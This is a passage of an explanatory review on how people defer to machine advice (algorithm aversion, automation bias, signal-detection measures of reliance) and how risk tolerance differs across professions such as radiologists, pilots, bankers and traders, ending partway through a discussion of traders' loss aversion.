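# Does Professional Risk Tolerance Change How Much People Defer to Machine Judgments?

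## What deference to machines is and why professions might differ

Deference to a machine, which researchers also call reliance, means adopting its judgment instead of one's own. A radiologist must decide whether to defer when she sees nothing suspicious on a scan but diagnostic software marks a shadow as a possible tumor. Trusting her own reading leaves the patient untreated if the shadow is a tumor, while trusting the software leads to an unnecessary biopsy if it is harmless. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) review earlier research showing that experienced radiologists more often ignored correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice more easily misled novices.

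The radiologist's software is a decision aid, which is any system that advises a person on a decision the person makes, from a cockpit alarm to a language model. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. Automation bias is relying on a machine instead of checking, and so making errors that checking would have prevented. A radiologist who follows the software's wrong advice and orders the needless biopsy without looking at the shadow again makes a commission error. If she had looked again carefully and still found the mark plausible, she would have been wrong, but not because of automation bias. She makes an omission error if the software marks nothing and she therefore misses a tumor that she would have caught alone.

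Algorithm appreciation, which Jennifer Logg and colleagues documented in 2019, is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. This tendency is not necessarily a mistake.

### Two research traditions

The idea of algorithm aversion comes from research on judgment, where psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) recounts the history. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better than the people. A pooled analysis of 136 studies in 2000 found that formulas outperformed people by 10% on average. Researchers in this field were puzzled that experts kept ignoring the formulas.

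Automation bias comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, and much of that research took place in cockpits. Trained crews with working instruments in front of them relied too much on automation, acting on a false alert or missing a fault because no alert came. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines the same problem in incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defenses, and warns that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

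Judgment researchers and human factors researchers each tend to design experiments around one kind of mistake. In judgment experiments, the algorithm usually beats the participant on average, so departing from it reduces accuracy. In human factors experiments, the researchers often make the aid fail at a moment they choose, so following it causes the error. As a result, someone who followed every recommendation would look sensible in a forecasting experiment but reckless in a flight simulator.

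One person can therefore show both. The radiologist may overrule a correct mark in the morning because it contradicts what she saw, then skim a scan in the afternoon because the software left it blank. Persuading her to follow the software more often would make the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. To avoid both, she has to get better at judging when the software is right, which is harder. Counting how often she agrees with it cannot measure that skill.

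### The founding experiments on aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues named algorithm aversion and ran five experiments on it with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants acted as admissions officers. They read real business school students' applications, which included details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted the percentile each student had reached among classmates. In the other two, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. A statistical model made forecasts from the same kinds of information.

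Most participants first went through a practice round of 15 students or 10 states, with no money at stake. Four of the experiments randomly assigned what participants saw in that round. Some made forecasts and learned their errors, some saw the model's forecasts and its errors, and some did both. A control group skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. In the original admissions experiment, that choice covered ten forecasts, each paying a dollar if it was within five percentiles of the true value.

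| Experiment | Task | Participants | Model's rival | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | 361 | Oneself | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | Students | 206 | Oneself | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | Oneself | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | Oneself | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
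| 4 | Students | 354 | Another participant | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

The model was far from perfect at predicting students' success, but its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the human forecasts. Nevertheless, in all four experiments that varied the practice round, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. In the larger airline experiment, 54% of the control group chose the model, compared with 42% of those who had seen both the model's forecasts and the human ones. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the humans. In three of the four experiments with a comparison group, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the smaller airline experiment, the difference could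 have been chance.

The confidence ratings suggest that people avoided the model because seeing it err made them trust it less. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Seeing their own, larger errors barely reduced people's confidence in their own forecasts. People also expected too much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, the control group thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Pride in their own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. Dietvorst told Knowledge at Wharton that the team had expected people to like the algorithm more once they saw how good it was.

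These experiments are limited as evidence about professionals. The participants were visitors to a university laboratory, in their early twenties on average, and online workers in their thirties. They were not recruited for experience in admissions or air traffic, and the researchers did not measure their risk tolerance. The choice in the admissions task was also all or nothing, whereas a radiologist can accept one mark and reject the next. The paper addresses expertise only in a footnote about a 1986 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and performed worse as a result.

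### How general aversion is

Later evidence suggests that aversion depends much more on circumstances than the 2015 paper's title implies. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It measures preferences using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives product sales forecasts as a case where people prefer AI. For skin cancer diagnosis they prefer humans, even though AI has proved at least as good at it, because patients want someone to consider them individually.

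*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people. On average, participants showed a small aversion to AI (d = −0.21), but the effect has been close to zero in the most recent years and is smaller in more realistic studies. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), another meta-analysis, found that acceptance also varies with what the AI can do and the role it plays.

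Individual experiments suggest some circumstances that affect how people judge algorithms. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described an admissions test in which either a human officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who would go on to fail. Participants judged the algorithm's mistake more harshly if they had read that humans normally did this job. The bias shrank or vanished if they had read that algorithms had done it for ten years and that 85% of colleges used them. A second scenario, on quality control for loudspeakers, tested the same idea. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025) found in forecasting experiments that guidance on each method's accuracy could cancel the effect of feedback. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked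 people to grade answers to economic questions attributed to either economists or chatbots, and found no preference for the economists.

Researchers disagree partly because they define aversion differently. As Antoniou notes, some use the term when people discount a computer's advice more heavily than identical human advice, whether or not the computer's advice is good. The meta-analyses likewise count preferences for humans over AI. A patient who prefers a good doctor to a mediocre program is averse in that sense but is not making a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people rejected a model that was demonstrably better, which is a narrower and more harmful kind of aversion. The newer averages do not overturn that result, but they do rule out treating aversion as people's default.

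They also reveal little directly about professionals, since much of the evidence comes from consumers and online volunteers. Its quality is also a concern. *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) reports that fewer than a tenth of the hundreds of experimental papers Collins read had openly available data, and hardly any had preregistered their analysis. Pooling many studies does not correct these weaknesses.

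### What the word "professional" bundles together

If pilots or traders defer differently because they are professionals, skill and experience are obvious possible reasons. Knowing the task helps a person spot bad advice, but it also makes them more confident that they don't need advice, even when it is good. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude from earlier research that this confidence is the main reason experts discount advice. In their own experiment on personal finance decisions, an AI that sometimes withheld advice raised acceptance among people who considered themselves experts and tended to lower it among those who did not. Participants rated their own expertise, regardless of credentials, so years of service are at best a rough measure of the confidence that seems to matter.

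Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to accept a chance of a worse outcome in return for a better expected one. Two surgeons with identical careers can differ in it. Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti gives one reason to expect risk tolerance to affect deference. As Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes it, people may choose human forecasters because human accuracy varies more, and they will accept a higher chance of a terrible forecast for a higher chance of a superb one.

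Risk exposure is how often a job involves serious danger or loss, and whether that falls on the worker or on others. A pilot's mistake endangers the pilot as well as the passengers, while a radiologist's mistake harms the patient and a trader's mostly harms the firm. Exposure doesn't reliably indicate tolerance, since a bomb disposal technician works with danger every week and may be the most cautious person in the unit. Exposure may still affect deference independently of tolerance. In the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Massey said he suspected that people resist algorithms more when the stakes are higher, though the evidence at that point was only incidental.

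Suppose a study finds that pilots accept 90% of their system's recommendations and radiologists accept 70% of theirs. Risk tolerance could explain the gap, if people with a particular attitude to risk choose to become pilots. So could training, since airlines drill crews in procedures for responding to alerts. Pilots may also defer because their own lives depend on the outcome. Or the gap could come from the systems rather than the people. If the cockpit system is right 95% of the time and the hospital's 75%, both groups may be following the advice about as often as is warranted. The findings on personal treatment and convention suggest two more explanations. Radiologists may defer less because each scan belongs to a particular patient, and pilots may defer more because automation has been normal in cockpits for decades.

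Comparing more professions does not solve this, because experience, risk tolerance and exposure change together from one job to the next. To separate these factors, a researcher can measure each person's risk tolerance and compare colleagues who have the same job, similar experience and the same decision aid. A researcher can also assign the stakes at random, so that exposure differs between otherwise similar groups. Comparing juniors with seniors in one profession holds the job roughly constant, but people who could not stand the risk may have left before they became senior.

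The same distinctions matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The people who check, approve, stop or audit what these systems do come from software engineering, security, medicine, finance and the armed forces, and they bring their working habits with them. An overseer can approve a harmful action because the system recommended it, miss one that no monitor flagged, or block useful work after seeing the system make a single mistake. If risk tolerance drives these errors, an employer could test for it when hiring. If experience drives them, training would help more. If the cause is exposure to a job's dangers, replacing a radiologist with a pilot will achieve little, because neither would face their old job's dangers in the new one. The employer would do better to change who is held responsible for mistakes.

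## How deference is measured

Researchers measure deference in several ways, and the same person can score high on one measure and low on another. Most measures record how far a person moves toward the machine's answer, and fewer account for whether that answer was right.

### How far people follow

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the machine's, and then gives a final one. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), which used the measure to test how people take financial advice from a language model, credits it to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer:

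$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it exactly. Moving away from the advice or overshooting it gives a value outside that range, which researchers often reset to 0 or 1.

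*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) compares weight of advice with a measure of how close the final answer is to the machine's. If the machine's answer is 60, someone who moves from 40 to 58 and someone who starts and stays at 58 both end two points away, but their weights of advice are 0.9 and 0.

The formula does not include the true value. Moving from 40 to 55 is a large improvement if the true value is 60, but it makes a correct guess wrong if the true value is 40. Averages can also mislead, because a group with a mean weight of 0.5 may consist of people who all moved halfway to the machine's answer, or of people half of whom adopted that answer and half of whom ignored it.

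People can't move partway toward the machine's advice on a yes-or-no decision, so researchers count switches instead. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define the switch fraction as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) count only the decisions on which the person and the machine first disagreed. Someone who disagrees with the machine on 20 decisions out of 100 and switches on 10 of those has a switch rate of 10% by the first definition and 50% by the second. The narrower count is more informative, since people rarely abandon an answer that the machine has just confirmed. In a trial with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of the students abandoned a confirmed answer.

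With alarms, it also matters whether the person is deferring to an alarm or to the absence of one. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures compliance as the share of flagged bags that the screener also rejects, and reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, as the share of unflagged bags that the screener also passes. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites evidence that false alarms weaken compliance while missed targets weaken reliance, so the same screener can show high compliance and low reliance, or the reverse.

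Delegation means handing over a task without first seeing the machine's answer, as people did when they let a model's forecasts determine their bonus in the 2015 aversion experiments. One such choice covers many decisions, so researchers cannot tell from it whether the person would have caught the bad ones. The choice may also have little to do with accuracy. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four simulated tasks at once and could automate any of them at any time. They handed over target tracking and resource management, which need constant adjustment, more often than communications or system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt suggesting automation when their workload was high.

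Researchers can also ask people what they would pay for advice before seeing it. If every right answer earns a dollar, and a person gets 70 of 100 right alone and 78 with the machine's help, the advice is worth eight dollars to them. Someone who would get 85 right alone might sensibly offer nothing, so a low offer may reflect skill instead of aversion to the machine. A person who dislikes risk might offer more than eight dollars for steadier earnings. This makes the measure awkward for studying risk tolerance, because the offer already partly reflects it. A buyer may also ignore the advice after paying. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe a related method, the economic trust game, in which players stake money on a partner, but note that researchers have yet to validate many of these games with machine partners.

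### Right advice and wrong advice

Researchers can measure deference more fully by separating decisions where the advice was right from those where it was wrong. Suppose a radiologist makes yes-or-no judgments on 100 scans with advice from software that is right on 80 of them.

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong advice | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

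She followed 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 60%. These make up only 12% of all her decisions, so a study that reported only the 12% would make her look careful. That 12% also depends on how accurate the software is. If the software were right on 95 scans and she still followed 60% of its wrong advice, the 12% would fall to 3%.

She rejected eight of the software's wrong answers and ten of its right ones. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so she was right on 70 + 8 = 78 scans. The software alone would have been right on 80.

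### Discrimination and following threshold

The radiologist's results depend on her discrimination, which is how well she tells right advice from wrong, and her following threshold, which is how readily she follows advice of either kind. Signal detection theory, which models how people pick out signals from noise, can separate the two. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI advice by treating right advice as the signal.

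The model assumes that each recommendation strikes the person as more or less plausible. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap, like two bell curves with different centers. The person follows anything above a certain level of plausibility. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centers in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between them:

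$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

H is the share of right advice that the person follows, and F is the share of wrong advice that the person follows. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. For the radiologist, H is 70/80 = 0.875 and F is 12/20 = 0.60, which gives z values of about 1.15 and 0.25. Her d′ is therefore about 0.90. It would be 0 if she followed right and wrong advice equally often. Her c is about −0.70, and a negative c means she leans toward following advice.

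Now compare her with two invented colleagues who use the same software and each follow only 6 of the 20 wrong recommendations.

| Radiologist | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c | Scans right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 0.90 | −0.70 | 78 |
| Reluctant colleague | 52 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 66 |
| Discerning colleague | 70 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 1.67 | −0.31 | 84 |

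The reluctant colleague follows less wrong advice because he follows less advice altogether. He is no better than the original radiologist at spotting errors, and his score is much worse. The discerning colleague rejects the same amount of wrong advice but still follows as much right advice as the original radiologist. If a study reported only how often people followed wrong advice, these two colleagues would look the same.

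A study in which the machine is never wrong can measure how often people follow good advice (H) but not how often they follow bad advice (F). In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the AI always recommended one of two good options. When it advised on every decision, people who considered themselves experts switched to its recommendation 38.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. The experiment doesn't show whether the self-rated experts would also have rejected more bad advice. Refusing the AI's recommendation was not always a mistake, because it recommended the second good option to anyone who had already chosen the first.

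A lower threshold is sometimes better. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, the best threshold depends on the value of each of the four possible outcomes. It also depends on how often the machine is right. For advice, the standard result is:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of advice that is wrong}}{\text{share that is right}} \times \frac{\text{cost of following wrong advice}}{\text{cost of rejecting right advice}}\right)$$

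If both mistakes do equal harm, the original radiologist's best threshold is about −1.55. She would then follow roughly 78 of the 80 right recommendations and 17 of the 20 wrong ones, and score 81. If following wrong advice did four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, her best threshold would be 0. Two professions with equal discrimination may be right to follow machines at different rates because their mistakes do different amounts of harm.

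In practice, people's thresholds tend to be high. Berger and colleagues analyzed 41,809 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with people, they rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, but adopted it in only 34% of the cases where it was right. This suggests that the high rejection rate reflects a general reluctance to take the advice more than skill at catching errors. The two rates imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63.

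The AI was 87% accurate at judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, while people were 51% accurate, so they would have done better simply by following it more often. At classifying book reviews as positive or negative, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%. Following the AI more often on that task would have helped little unless people also became much better at telling when it was right.

### Why the first answer matters

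A weakness of the four-cell table is that it counts every agreement as following. A radiologist who never looked at the software's output might still be right on 70% of scans, whether or not the software was right. She would then match 56 of its 80 right answers and 6 of its 20 wrong ones by coincidence. Her d′ would be 1.05, so she would appear to judge the advice better than the original radiologist, who used it.

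Recording first answers solves this. Suppose the original radiologist would have been right on 70% of scans without the software, and never changed an answer that matched the software's. Her first answers would then match 56 of its right recommendations and 6 of its wrong ones. Where they disagreed, she switched to the software's answer on 14 of the 24 scans where it was right and 6 of the 14 where it was wrong. On these disagreements her c is close to 0 and her d′ is only 0.39, which means that much of her apparent skill at judging advice came from her skill at reading scans.

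In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) recorded how 259 Swedish doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums, first without help and then with suggestions from an invented AI that was right on 18. When participants had first been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). When they had first been right and the AI was wrong, they ended up wrong in 174 of 322 cases (54%). On these figures, they could not tell good advice from bad.

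But that conclusion is too harsh, given the study's design. Without the AI, participants were right 67% of the time on the 18 photographs with right advice but only 41% of the time on the three with wrong advice, so the wrong advice came where they were less able to catch it. Participants also changed 284 right answers to wrong ones even though the AI supported the right answer, which suggests that some changes came from answering twice. A comparison group that answered twice without advice would show how many.

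### Stated trust and behavior

Asking people how much they trust a machine is easier than recording what they do, and researchers have often used trust ratings in place of records of behavior. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

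Ranes and colleagues also found a gap between reported trust and use among the Army aviators. They asked the aviators about their general trust in technology before the simulation and their trust in this system after each trial. Aviators with more general trust also reported more trust in the system, but neither measure predicted how often they turned the automation on or how long they left it running. They used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. With only 17 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

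People's reliance on a machine can differ from their trust in it, partly because they compare the machine with themselves. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. A pilot may trust an autopilot a great deal and still fly manually because she trusts herself more. Convenience also matters. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, citing its hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily, partly because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert.

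Srinivasan and Thomason found a much closer link between trust and deference by measuring trust at a different time. Their participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every problem, once they had learned whether the AI was right. The rating strongly predicted whether they followed the AI on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. In signal detection terms, trust seems to have shifted their threshold for accepting advice, since they followed more of both the right and the wrong advice when they trusted the AI more.

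The correlations between trust and switching, from 0.80 to 0.95, overstate how well a rating predicts a single choice. The researchers averaged the decisions made at each trust level before correlating them, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. The findings are compatible with the weak correlations elsewhere because a rating taken moments before a decision reflects how the machine has just performed, while a general questionnaire is used to compare people. Comparing professions requires predicting how people differ, and stated trust is a poor guide to that.

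### What a study needs

To show whether risk tolerance changes deference, and whether for the better, a study has to include both right and wrong advice, on cases that are equally hard without help. It also needs plenty of wrong advice, because with only three wrong recommendations per person, many people will follow none or all of them, which makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, someone who follows none of three wrong recommendations gets a rate of 12.5%, while someone who follows none of 20 gets 2.4%, so an equally perfect record looks much worse on the shorter test.

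Participants must give a first answer before they see the machine's advice, and researchers must measure risk tolerance separately, for instance through choices between a sure payment and a gamble. Inferring risk tolerance from how much someone defers to the machine would be circular. Everyone should also face the same rewards and penalties, since different ones would justify different thresholds for deferring even among people with the same risk tolerance.

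Finally, the analysis has to compare people of similar unaided skill. If bolder traders are also better traders, they will have less to gain from advice, and researchers could mistake an effect of skill for an effect of boldness. How skill affects the use of advice is uncertain. Berger and colleagues divided people by their accuracy without AI and found no systematic differences in discrimination or threshold between high and low performers. Experiments with professionals are also scarce. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on laypeople or online workers.

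## How far professions differ in risk tolerance

Researchers measure risk tolerance by offering people a choice between a sure payment and a gamble, asking them to rate themselves, asking about risk-taking in separate areas of life, or describing a situation from their job and asking what they would do. The same profession can look bold on one measure and cautious on another.

### How researchers measure it

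In *Higher order risk attitudes of financial experts*, Bottasso, Duchêne and colleagues (2022) used a lottery task in which participants' choices affected their earnings. Participants made five choices between a sure amount, which ranged from 20 to 40 units of money, and an even chance of 65 or 5 units. The gamble was worth 35 units on average, so someone who took a sure 30 gave up an average of 5 units to avoid the risk. The more often people took the sure amount, the less risk tolerant they were on this measure.

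Self-ratings are quicker, and many surveys use a single question about how willing a person is to take risks in general. Longer questionnaires ask separately about areas such as investment, health and recreation, since someone who climbs mountains may keep all their savings in the bank. Job scenarios are more specific still, such as asking a pilot whether to continue through a storm. They come closest to the decisions people face at work, but they also test knowledge. Someone may choose to fly on because they don't know what a storm can do to an aircraft, even if they have little tolerance for risk.

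Results from these methods barely correlate with one another. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, collected 39 measures from 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. People's choices in lotteries and similar tasks had an average correlation of 0.06 with their self-ratings and 0.08 with their choices in other such tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.06 means that someone in the bolder half on one measure has about a 52% chance of being in the bolder half on the other. The average correlation between self-ratings was somewhat higher, at 0.20.

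Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found much the same in long-running surveys covering more than 350 measures. The average correlation between measures was 0.17, and it was about 0.1 or less between different types of measure. Lottery-type tasks were also unreliable. Random error accounted for about three quarters of the variation in people's scores on them, and about 40% of the variation in self-ratings. But unreliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, compared with 11% for whether two measures concerned the same area of life.

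Risk tolerance is partly general, however. Frey's team found a general tendency to take risks across people's self-ratings and their reported habits, such as smoking. This tendency was stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores six months apart. But it explained little or nothing of what people did in the lotteries, and the team also found tendencies specific to areas such as health, money, driving and work. Someone who is generally more willing to take risks than most people can therefore still be careful at work.

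### People choose jobs that suit them

A profession may be cautious simply because cautious people choose it. To test this, researchers need to know how risk tolerant people are when they start work and whether that changes afterward. *Occupational Sorting of School Graduates* (2014) reports that, in a large representative survey, young people who were more willing to take risks around the time they began their careers tended to enter occupations with riskier earnings.

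Studies that follow people for longer suggest that most of the difference is there from the start of their careers. In *Risk aversion and public sector employment*, Chang tracked the assets of 6,276 South Korean employees from 2000 to 2017. People who started out in the public sector held about 68% of their wealth in property, which Chang treated as the safer asset, compared with 63% for those who started in private firms. The gap did not change significantly over their careers. However, whether a young employee owns property also depends on their family's money.

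German surveys show similar results. Ayaita and Stürmer (2020), in *Risk aversion and the teaching profession*, found that teachers were more risk averse than people in other occupations, including other civil servants, especially about their careers. Risk-averse people were drawn to teaching, but they found no sign that teaching made people more risk averse. Lee, Wang and Tai (2026), in *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization*, used data from 2008 to 2018 and found that public-sector work had little or no effect on people's risk aversion over time.

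Even the stereotype of the cautious official may be wrong. Experiments in *Are Public Managers More Risk Averse* found public managers no more risk averse than private ones, and possibly less so under some conditions. Teaching and the civil service attract cautious people because they offer job security. We can infer little from this about who becomes a fighter pilot or an infantry officer, since those jobs may combine a steady salary with a serious chance of injury.

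### Training teaches which risks are unacceptable

Professionals also learn rules about risk, and they may apply them only when they think of themselves as at work. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2017), in *Do Professional Norms in the Banking Industry Favor Risk-taking?*, tested this with 128 employees of an international bank. They randomly assigned some employees to answer seven questions about their job and the others to answer seven on unrelated topics, such as how much television they watched. Each employee then decided how much of $200 to invest in an asset with an even chance of returning 2.5 times the investment or nothing.

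Bankers who had just answered questions about their job invested over 20% less. The researchers got a very similar result with 142 employees of other banks, but no significant effect among 133 people who worked outside banking. Because the researchers assigned the questions at random, differences in personality or wealth between bankers and other people cannot explain the result. By contrast, An, Jiang and Xu found in *Professional norms and risk-taking of bank employees* that reminding bankers of their profession raised risky investment by 5.2 percentage points among those who expected their colleagues to take more risk than they did, and had no significant effect on the rest. Professional norms may thus make bankers more cautious or bolder, depending on how much risk they think their colleagues take.

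The most direct evidence on pilots comes from De Morais, Giollo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*. They gave six hypothetical scenarios to 36 professional pilots and 36 people with no flight experience. Three were about hazards in flight. In a fourth, a rescuer who had already saved 20 people could return with them or try to save 30 more, with a 50% chance of losing everyone. The gamble would save 25 people on average, so refusing it is risk averse in the strict sense. The other two were versions of a classic psychology problem in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. One version described the outcomes as deaths and the other as lives saved.

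| Scenario | Risky option | Pilots who chose it | Lay people who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather radar | Turn it off | 0% | 22% |
| Serious failure | Proceed despite the risk | 0% | 31% |
| Storm | Keep to the route | 0% | 47% |
| Rescue | Try to save 30 more | 0% | 18% |
| Certain deaths | Gamble to reduce them | 100% | 65% |
| Certain lives saved | Gamble to save more | 43% | 47% |

No pilot took the risky option in any of the flight scenarios, yet every pilot gambled in the abstract problems when the alternative was certain deaths. If pilots were cautious people in general, they should have gambled less than the lay group in the abstract problems too. De Morais and colleagues attribute the caution in flight to training and safety culture. They argue that experienced pilots recognize a familiar danger and act on it quickly, and that they refuse some hazards outright instead of weighing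 the probabilities. The abstract problems contained no familiar danger, and there the pilots behaved as people usually do, taking more risk to avoid a loss than to increase a gain. Whether a problem was worded as a gain or a loss affected them more than it affected the lay group.

The study is too small and simple to settle the matter. With 36 pilots, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Some of the percentages, such as 43% of 36 pilots, don't match a whole number of people, so some answers may be missing. De Morais and colleagues also appear to overstate the certainty of one result. They report a p-value below 0.005 after correction for the radar question, but the usual test for a difference of 0 versus 8 people out of 36 gives about 0.005 before any correction for testing six scenarios.

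A larger problem is that the gap may reflect the two groups' knowledge of flying more than their attitudes to risk. Pilots also know which answer their instructors would want, and a questionnaire does not measure what they would do on a delayed flight with little fuel to spare. The comparison does not adjust for age, sex or education. The pilots answered only once, after training, so the study cannot show what their attitudes to risk were before it.

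The researchers also gave the scenarios to a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, which chose the risky option in all of them except the one about lives saved. This is a single case with a weak model, but it shows that a machine's answers can match people's on abstract problems and still differ from every pilot's on flying.

### Experience of losses and danger changes attitudes

Experience could also change people's attitudes to risk. Bottasso and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Alain Cohn's team, in which finance professionals who saw a chart of falling prices then took less risk than those who saw rising prices. Later experiments did not find this pattern in students. Such a chart may affect only people who have experienced a real crash, though Cohn's experiment shows only a brief change in mood or expectations.

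Evidence on violence is less consistent. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal cite two studies of civilians. In a 2012 study in Burundi, Maarten Voors and colleagues found that people exposed to violence were more willing to take risks. In a 2014 study in Afghanistan, Michael Callen and colleagues found that people exposed to violence had a stronger preference for certainty after recalling a frightening experience. The effect of violence on risk tolerance may therefore depend on the setting.

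In a study published in 2008, William Killgore and colleagues surveyed 1,252 US Army soldiers after they returned from Iraq. Those who had been through more violent combat reported being more willing to take risks. Combat may have made them bolder, perhaps because surviving made them feel invincible, but bolder soldiers may also have volunteered for more dangerous work. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure the same soldiers' risk tolerance before and after deployment and compare them with soldiers who stayed at home.

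### Traders, advisers and physicians

Finance has the most comparisons between professionals and other people, and not all of them show professionals taking more risk. Bottasso and colleagues tested 173 financial experts at a conference in Milan. On average, the experts took the sure amount in 2.4 of five lottery choices, compared with 3.4 for a representative Dutch sample and 3.6 for Dutch students. But in a further choice between two gambles, 36% of the experts took the safer one, almost the same as the 37% of students who did. The Dutch results were also seven years older than the experts', and the experts played for four times as much money. Bottasso's team also review other experiments, which found professionals bolder only when they faced losses, or no different from students.

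In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) expected traders to be less prone to this bias than students. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. It is myopic when people judge each bet separately instead of as part of a series. In the working-paper version, Haigh and List (2002) recruited 54 people from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants had 100 units and could bet any part of them, with a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a two-in-three chance of losing it.

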